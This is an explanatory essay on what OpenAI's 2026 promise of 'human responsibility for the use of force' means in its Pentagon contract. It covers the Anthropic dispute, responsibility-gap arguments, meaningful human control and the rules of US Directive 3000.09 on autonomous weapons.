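# Human responsibility for the use of force in military AI contracts, and whether technical safeguards can enforce it

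## How language models came into military use, and why the condition arose

Human responsibility for the use of force is the principle that a named human being answers, morally and legally, for an attack even when artificial intelligence helps to find, choose or attack the target. It became a condition of business on 27 February 2026, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the classified networks of the US Department of War (the secondary name of the Department of Defense since 2025; "the Pentagon" refers to either). In a post quoted by the German broadcaster DW, Altman listed "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems" among OpenAI's most important safety principles, and said that the Pentagon agreed with it and that it was in the agreement. A day later, in *Our agreement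 with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published part of the contract and described technical safeguards that it would run itself to check that nobody crossed its limits.

The products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then summarise a report, answer questions, write code or, when connected to other software, carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody designed them for war, and for a while their makers kept them out of military use. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban a year later, as The Intercept reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

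### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. For targets that turn up during an operation, US doctrine splits it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

For example, analysts "find" a truck-mounted missile launcher when a satellite image or an intercepted radio call suggests that one is somewhere in a valley. They "fix" it by working out its exact position and checking that it isn't a timber lorry. Drones or radar "track" it as it moves. In the "target" step, which is only one part of what people call targeting, staff officers pick a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and check the strike against the law of war, and a commander decides whether to approve it. A crew then "engages" the launcher by firing at it. Afterwards, analysts "assess" from new images whether the launcher is destroyed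 or needs a second strike.

A language model can be used at almost any of these points. Intelligence agencies collect far more transcripts and reports than their analysts can read, and early in the chain a model can summarize a week of them in a page. It can rank a few hundred candidate sites and give reasons for the ranking. It can help with planning by matching aircraft and weapons to targets or drafting the orders. It could also direct a weapon by turning plain-language instructions into commands that drones carry out. Early in 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and both SpaceX and Anthropic reportedly made pitches, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

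Most of what outsiders know about actual military use of language models concerns Claude, which is made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran for purposes that included "target identification". That is much closer to the use of force than summarising reports, though the phrase doesn't make clear whether Claude proposed targets or helped analysts describe targets they had already found.

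### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Phalanx gun on US warships is an old example. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself, but a sailor can switch it off.

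A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected. One example is the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine from companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to Transformer, a person picks the target and the drone then carries out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. The category depends on who chose the target, so a drone can fly and strike with nobody at the controls and still be semi-autonomous.

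A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people to consider, but does not release weapons itself. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It gathers imagery and sensor data on one screen and marks possible targets. Claude was already running on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven toolkit before the events of 2026, as Breaking Defense reports in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Public evidence suggests that militaries now use language models mostly for decision support, so a rule about autonomous weapons alone would not cover most of what the models do in war.

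How close fully autonomous weapons are depends partly on the definition. Transformer wrote in early March 2026 that none of the drones then fighting in Ukraine was fully autonomous, because humans were still involved somewhere in the chain. By 24 August, according to The Intercept, the New York Times was describing the use of fully autonomous drones running machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Amodei uses the term only for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. A Phalanx with a sailor ready to switch it off is autonomous under the directive, but probably not "fully autonomous" in Amodei's sense. People in this dispute often shift between the two meanings.

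Where the software runs matters too. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre, and people or machines reach it over a network. In an edge deployment, it runs on a device in the field, such as a chip inside a drone, and keeps working when the connection drops.

### The prototype contracts of July 2025

The business relationship began in earnest on 14 July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each award. The office gave few details about the work beyond "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out chains of tasks rather than just answer questions.

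The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract papers. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting. All four contracts also referred to refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom The Intercept interviewed, thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies later announced. The wording alone is weaker evidence than that, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon and the government blacked out much of the rest. But it does establish that autonomous systems were part of the plans from the start, for Anthropic as well as the other companies.

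Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in classified work. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its work on classified networks to June 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models for unclassified work. Anthropic was the only original partner in that platform that also had models in classified workflows, through Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The Pentagon had therefore come to depend on one company for its most sensitive work, and that company had firm views about what its models should be used for.

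### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave the department 180 days, until early July, to add language allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the government technology reseller Carahsoft. That language would let the Pentagon use a commercial model for anything US law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

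Anthropic was by then negotiating a follow-up to its 2025 contract, to cover classified networks, and it wanted exceptions. The Pentagon's case against them was partly a matter of administration. A senior official told Axios that haggling with a vendor over individual uses was not practical, as The Decoder relays in *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The same official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to drop, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, and that one of the three had already accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard. (OpenAI later wrote that its classified deployment would include no "guardrails off" models. The official may have had existing, unclassified work in mind, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict.)

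On 26 February, Amodei publicly set out Anthropic's two red lines. One was that Claude could not be used for mass domestic surveillance. He accepted its use for foreign intelligence, but wrote that the law had not caught up with what AI can do domestically. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, he said, and a powerful model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He was therefore objecting to "any lawful use" itself, since by his own account the practice he feared was partly legal.

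Amodei's other red line was fully autonomous weapons, though his objection was narrower than many reports suggested. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might prove vital too. But he said current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and the oversight such weapons need did not exist. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, agreed about the technology's limits, writing in a post that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

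Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that to his knowledge the two exceptions had never hindered its use of Claude. If he was right, the Pentagon had little practical reason to fight them. But Anthropic was insisting on exceptions for uses that nobody had yet requested, and the Pentagon could reasonably see this as claiming a veto over future uses.

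### The break, and OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to accept unrestricted use. It had offered compromise wording, but Anthropic said this came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

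OpenAI's deal followed within hours. Shortly before the deal, Altman had defended Anthropic on CNBC and suggested that most of the field shared its red lines. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he told his staff that same afternoon that an agreement might be emerging. He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

Altman's post suggests why the Pentagon could accept from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. He wrote that the Pentagon already reflects the principles in law and policy. Anthropic had asked for exceptions to lawful use, while OpenAI granted all lawful uses and relied on existing law and policy for the limit. OpenAI's published clause therefore rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons only where those rules already require human control. OpenAI maintains that the result is stronger than Anthropic's earlier contract because it adds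 technical safeguards and the company's own cleared staff to the wording. If that is right, much of the contract's strength comes from the safeguards. Without them, it would require about the same human responsibility as the Pentagon's own rules.

### The classified networks since May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of AI companies. The current version of the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight: SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the morning's press release. The companies' products may run on networks for secret data and on the more restricted tier above, "for lawful operational use". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies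 were still settling the details of their contracts.

Anthropic was not among them, and relations have not recovered. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Courts have split over the designation, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing of the case it lost was still pending that day (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The two sides also describe their dispute differently. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield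 management and weapons development, each of which covers far more than the fully autonomous weapons that Amodei had named.

The remaining companies have accepted lawful use as the standard, and OpenAI has added its promise about human responsibility. But a developer may not be able to see how its model is then used. Bloomberg reporters asked Amodei whether Claude had played any part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Does the condition require the people who use such a model to answer for a strike afterwards, or to decide on it beforehand? And what in the contract or the software could make a system comply?

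## What human responsibility means, and how it differs from human control

Altman's phrase, "human responsibility for the use of force", does not specify when a human must be involved. Within two weeks of the announcement, Glover (2026) pointed out in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that the words "could imply accountability after the fact", whereas Anthropic's push for oversight suggested that people would have to take part before or during the decision to use lethal force. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first reading retrospective responsibility, the judgement that others pass on a person for what they did, and the second prospective responsibility, a duty that a person has in advance, often because of a role.

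For example, an officer may set a warship's defensive gun, such as the Phalanx, to automatic, and the sailor who could switch it off may have only seconds to do so.

Another example is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors pick up something to attack. An officer might send one to look for air-defence vehicles. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, described an American project of this type, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. It was to search 33 square miles with laser radar and select both the target and one of three warhead settings by itself.

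In the last case, a language model reads a week of intelligence reports, ranks 200 sites, and gives two sentences of reasons for each. An officer approves the top 40, and aircrews bomb them.

Who is responsible if each system makes a mistake that kills civilians? Suppose the gun hits a medical helicopter, the munition hits a crane truck, and number 17 on the list turns out to be a clinic.

### Five senses of "responsible"

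The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain who is "responsible" in several senses. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, he sorted the senses into four: role, causal, liability and capacity (being fit to answer for one's acts). Vincent lists six in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*. Five senses matter most for military force.

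In the weakest sense, being responsible for something just means helping to cause it, as a storm can be responsible for a shipwreck. The gun, its designers and the officer who switched it on all helped to cause the deaths in the helicopter, but that doesn't establish who, if anyone, was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* therefore distinguishes causal from moral responsibility.

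Someone can also be responsible in the prospective sense, by holding a duty. A captain is responsible for her passengers even on a voyage where nothing goes wrong, and the officer of the watch is responsible for the gun even when it doesn't fire. This sense matters most before anybody gets hurt.

Whether a person deserves blame depends on what she knew and what she could do. An officer deserves blame if she left the gun on automatic after hearing that a medical helicopter was on its way, but probably not if she checked everything and met a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

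Legal liability overlaps with blame but has its own conditions. Under strict liability, a defendant may owe compensation without having been careless. Criminal law usually requires more. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) list knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as conditions, and warn that holding people responsible without them may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

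Finally, a commander can be held responsible for what her subordinates did. She is guilty if she ordered a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be liable for crimes she didn't order, if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if she had authority over the perpetrators and could have done something, so it still requires some control.

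### Control, judgment and the loop

Control concerns what a person can do before or during an attack. People often describe it by a human's place in a "loop". A human in the loop, like the officer with the list, has to act before the weapon fires. A human on the loop, like the sailor beside the gun, watches a weapon that fires by itself and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop when nobody can intervene after launch, as with a munition that has no radio link.

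These labels describe how the human is connected to the system but not what the human understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite earlier writers' example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. She is in the loop, but she has neither the information nor the options to direct what happens.

Human judgment is a vaguer standard. It means that a person considered whether force was justified, possibly a week earlier, when deciding in which waters a gun could operate automatically. US policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment but doesn't specify when that judgment must be made.

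A person can be held responsible for a weapon without having any control over it. Suppose a navy appoints a lieutenant in an office ashore as "responsible officer for automatic weapons". He has never seen the gun, nobody asks him before switching it on, and he is asleep when it fires. The navy can still dismiss him over what it hits, and a minister can still tell parliament that a human was responsible.

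Philosophers call responsibility for what someone or something else did "vicarious", and Goetze's *Moral Entanglement* includes the behaviour of autonomous systems among the things a person can be vicariously responsible for. This kind of responsibility can be genuine. Parents who pay for a window their child broke take responsibility for the damage without admitting that they caused it. But a broken window is much easier to make up for than a clinic destroyed in an attack.

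### The responsibility gap

If a navy can always find a lieutenant, why do philosophers worry that there will be nobody to hold responsible? They are worried about whether anyone will *justly* bear the responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
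2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, sometimes only an implicit one, that specifies how it will behave. If it behaves as specified, the user is in control and answers for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine upsets this arrangement. It changes in use, and nobody can look inside a neural network and read what it has learned. Where it learns by trial and error, errors are part of how it works.
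4. Users often can't supervise such a machine either, because it has information that they lack or because it works too fast.
5. People won't give these machines up, since nothing simpler does the job.

There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building did anything wrong.

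The argument fits some weapons better than others. A ship's gun with fixed rules doesn't learn, so it falls under premise 2. Unlike the lift, a language model usually doesn't learn while in use, because its developers fix its parameters before release. But they can't tell how it will behave by inspecting those parameters, so that part of premise 3 applies.

Premise 4 fits the ranked list uncomfortably well. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and remarks that nobody would need such a machine if an expert could stand behind every one. Likewise, an officer with time to read all the material on 200 sites wouldn't need the ranking.

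Premise 1 looks too strong. Matthias considers the reply that we do know statistically how such machines behave, but dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Artillery officers have no guarantee either. They know roughly how widely their shells scatter, so armies hold them responsible for firing close to a village. If known error rates are enough to hold someone responsible for using artillery, they should be enough for a learning machine, provided that somebody has measured them in battlefield-like conditions. So at least part of the gap is a lack of testing, which people could in principle fix.

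Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody justly bears responsibility for the deaths in it. Without that, he thinks, we treat our enemies like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He then imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the AI does it.

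Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers, and a system that learns from its surroundings will do things that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. He doesn't hold the commander responsible either if the machine really did choose its own target, since a court would then punish her for a decision she didn't control. He argues that the machine can't be held responsible because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer, and in a way that would fill us with remorse if we had punished the wrong robot. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because nobody can be held responsible for what they do. He sees a parallel in child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them, but too young to bear the blame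 themselves.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it seems to, because he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons, whose users take on the risk of a stray shell when they fire. By that standard, the ship's gun leaves no gap in responsibility, and the loitering munition probably doesn't either, as long as its "choice" of target is only pattern matching. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects his argument outright and argues that nothing is wrong in principle with fully autonomous weapons.

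The case of the ranked list is harder to dismiss, even though it involves no autonomous weapon. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that an AI has sorted into friend and foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for a decision that depended on the sorting if the sorting was wrong.

### Who might fill the gap

Armies already hold commanders responsible for some acts they didn't commit, even though an officer can't predict everything her soldiers will do. Under this doctrine, known as command responsibility, a commander answers for failing to stop or punish a soldier's crime. It doesn't apply to a drone's actions because a weapon can't commit a crime. The doctrine works better as an analogy, since it shows that people can fairly be held responsible for bad supervision. But this is fair only if the commander was able to supervise, so responsibility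 still depends on control.

A more direct reply puts the responsibility on whoever decided to use the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know you have left it to chance and can't blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she was in control when she chose to drink. The officer who launches the munition is in much the same position, because she had control when she decided where and when to launch it.

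Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version of this reply from the scholar Roorda. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that commanders who don't follow the procedures are clearly at fault.

This reply seems acceptable for the gun and the munition, provided the officer can find out how often the weapon makes mistakes. We blame the coin-tosser for gambling. An officer who knows that her munition mistakes one crane truck in 10,000 for a missile launcher has taken a different gamble from one who never asked, but she needs someone who can tell her the error rate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can know enough about their weapons. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous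 drone. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well trained its operators are. Requiring a commander to assess all this does not make her able to do it.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a way to assign responsibility that doesn't require such knowledge. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" and accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

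This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer, because someone who volunteers for responsibility can't complain that it was imposed without warning. It does less for the relatives of the people killed in the clinic, who wanted to know why they died. A general who signed for 10,000 strikes in January can't tell them. Her signature may still do some good if it gives her a reason to insist on testing and she has the power to refuse. Without that power, she is in the same position as the sleeping lieutenant, despite her higher rank.

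### Tracking reasons, and tracing to a person who understands

Control that is enough to support responsibility is usually called "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British organisation Article 36 put the phrase at the centre of the debate by arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Diplomats at the UN took up the phrase, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

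Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to give a philosophical account of meaningful human control. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Applied to machines, this idea gives two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

They call one of these conditions tracking. The system, including the people operating it, has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A correct result on one occasion isn't enough. If there were children at the target, for example, the system would have to register them and behave differently as a result. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by responding to the snow in the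 background of most of the wolf pictures. A model that ranks targets could fail in the same way, for instance by putting sites near the top because analysts had written a lot about them.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame her for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine.

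Something similar could easily happen with language models. Amodei could judge how reliable Claude was, but he didn't know whether it had played a part in the strike that killed the Iranian schoolchildren. An officer using the model may know about the strike in detail but have little idea how reliable the model is.

Neither condition requires a human at the moment of attack. The ship's gun can meet both on the open sea, where few other things move like a missile and a trained captain knows what the gun will do. In a crowded strait, the same gun may fail the tracking condition. The munition may meet the conditions over an empty desert but not over a town, where a bus can pull up beside the targeted launcher after the munition is fired and nothing in the weapon responds to it. The choice of place can therefore matter as much as the quality of the software. The officer with the list acts before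 every strike, yet tracking fails if the ranking follows the wrong feature. Tracing also fails if neither she nor anyone else who expects to answer for the strikes knows that the ranking might do this.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their theory has limits. A commander who commits a crime by knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack still satisfies both conditions. They also leave open whose reasons count and how much reliability is enough. Anyone writing a contract would have to settle both questions.

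### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would justly bear the blame, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title compares her to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

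Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers blamed on human error. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were sending water to the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one important tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had misclassified her, and the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, though, the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might pursue charges against the backup driver. (The driver had been looking down, possibly at her phone. Being in a crumple zone doesn't make someone innocent.)

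Elish studies how the press and official reports, mostly in America, assigned blame for a handful of accidents, rather than who was legally liable. In her counterexample, the manufacturer took the blame after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain, and months of inquiries had already pointed to the software by the time the story came out.

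The case of the ranked list looks more like the Uber case than the Therac-25 case. News of a bombed clinic could spread within hours, while an inquiry into the model would take months, and the officer's name would already be on the approval. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal for drivers to "sign off" on an automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. Approving a target can become a similar click. Experiments on how people review machine advice can test how often this happens.

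### The notions applied to the three cases

| | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Ranked target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the deaths | Gun, designers, officer who switched it on | Munition, designers, officer who launched it | Model, its developers, approving officer, aircrew |
| Holds the duty | Captain and officer of the watch | Launching officer and her commander | Approving officer and her commander |
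| Deserves blame | Whoever left it on despite known civilian traffic | Launching officer, if she ignored the error rate or never asked | Approving officer, if she could have checked and didn't |
| Criminal liability turns on | What the crew knew about the helicopter | What she knew about the area and the weapon | What she knew about the clinic and the model |
| Answers as a commander | Captain, for her crew's crimes but not for the gun's errors | Commander, for the launching officer's crimes | Commander, for the approving officer's crimes |
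| Place in the loop | On | Out, if there is no radio link | In |
| Where judgment comes in | Switching to automatic | Choosing area, time and type of target | Each approval, at least formally |
| Control over the particular attack | Seconds in which to stop it | None after launch | Complete on paper |
| Responsibility gap | Small | Small if somebody has measured the errors | Wide if nobody understands the ranking |
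| Tracking | Good on the open sea | Good where no civilians come and go | Unknown until somebody tests the ranking |
| Tracing | Trained captain | Launching officer, if well informed | Possibly nobody |
| Who is in the crumple zone | Sailor at the off switch | Launching officer | Approving officer, at high risk |
| Could someone accept responsibility in advance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case with the most human participation does worst on tracing, while the gun, which gives people almost no time to act, does fairly well. So the number of humans in the loop is a poor measure of control. But people can accept responsibility in advance in every case, however badly the system works.

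### Which makes the better standard

There are good reasons to prefer Altman's word, "responsibility," to "control." Requiring human approval of each shot would make the ship's gun useless, because a missile would arrive before anyone could deliberate. Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, thinks a rule requiring approval would avoid his dilemma for a while but wouldn't last. He expects air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and the enemy to target the radio links to human supervisors early. If armies dropped the rule in the first serious war, it wouldn't protect anyone. Responsibility doesn't depend on a working link, because the officer is responsible for launching a weapon whose link might fail.

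Human responsibility also covers decision-support software, which a rule about autonomous weapons would miss. It also gives the people who can prevent mistakes a motive to do so. An officer who knows she will be held responsible if a strike hits a clinic has good reason to demand test results, shorten the target list or decide not to use the munition. A rule that merely requires a human in the loop doesn't give her that motive, because she can satisfy it by pressing a button.

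Requiring human responsibility does not, on its own, rule out any weapon. An army could name someone as responsible even for a swarm that picks its own targets across a whole city, and say truthfully that a human was responsible. But the threat of blame can't deter that person if they have no influence over what the swarm does.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are so opaque and unpredictable that it would be difficult to hold individual operators or developers accountable. Criminal convictions usually require proof of knowledge and intention. So if a state replaces human control with a promise of human responsibility, a court might acquit the responsible person because she had no control over the weapon.

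This objection seems decisive against responsibility as the only standard. Defenders of that standard are right that control needn't come at the last moment. But an officer who demands test results and shortens the list is exercising control, so the best argument for responsibility works only where she has some control. For the principle to limit anything, the named person would need to understand the system, know how often it fails in conditions like those she faces, and have the authority to say no. Altman's sentence mentions none of these, so whether anyone has to provide them depends on the law and policy that OpenAI's contract refers to.

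## What law and military policy require of humans

The law of war places its duties on people, not weapons. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must direct it only at military targets, take feasible steps to verify those targets, and call it off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* applies this to autonomous weapons. An officer who launches a loitering munition, for example, must judge whether using it at that place and time would be lawful.

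Lawyers disagree about how close to an attack a commander must weigh the harm to civilians. Some think she can't do it without knowing the particular target, while others think she can do it in advance for a given area and period. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons settles the question, so in the United States the detail comes from policy, above all Directive 3000.09.

### The human-judgment standard

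The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the main requirement in one sentence. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

This rule governs weapon design. A loitering munition could satisfy it if the software lets an officer choose where the munition searches, for how long, and which types of vehicle it may attack. The design still complies if she makes the search area as wide as the software permits. She may, however, have broken a separate rule, which requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire). Neither rule specifies when she must make her decision.

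The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Its glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but doesn't say how much judgment the operator should exercise. The Arms Control Association pointed out the omission after the 2023 revision, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity left over from 2012. A Pentagon official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

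The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the right level of judgment varies by weapon and situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. That argument works well for the ship's gun, but how strict a flexible standard is depends on who applies it. Here, that is mostly Pentagon officials who review weapons in private.

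Another provision comes closer to requiring human control. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Suppose an officer limits the munition to 30 minutes and a stretch of road. If it has found nothing when the time is up, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Until then, nobody has to approve the vehicle it picks.

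### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons skip the review

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it.

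At the development stage, these officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, they must verify that the training, controls and doctrine have been shown to work, that programmers can correct unwanted behavior quickly, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the input data or the way troops use the weapon.

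Formal development starts fairly late. In major programs it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work, and in others it begins after a preliminary design review. Laboratories can therefore build early prototypes without senior approval. They still need that approval to put a prototype into operational use, because doing so counts as "fielding".

Approval also covers only the version that the officials reviewed. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. This could matter a great deal for a weapon that used a language model, because developers replace their models often. The directive has no test for whether a new model counts as a substantially different algorithm, so somebody would have to decide case by case.

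Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review altogether:

| Kind of system | Example | Senior review | Human role in a particular strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Drone that attacks a launcher an operator picked | No | An operator selects the target or a specific group of targets |
| Supervised weapon that defends bases, ships or vehicles against objects | Ship's gun firing at missiles | No | An operator can step in and stop the engagement |
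| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon used against objects | Jammer that cuts a drone's radio link | No | None specified beyond appropriate judgment |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Loitering munition that searches for air-defense vehicles | Twice | None specified beyond appropriate judgment |
| Software that isn't a weapon system | Ranked target list | Directive doesn't apply | None under the directive |

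Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose its target. A munition sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation counts as a "specific target group". The same munition is autonomous if it is set to attack any tank of a certain model. Some missiles count as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch, but their crews have to use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the sensor will detect only the targets they selected.

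The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and the operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A gun that fired by itself at people approaching a base would need senior approval.

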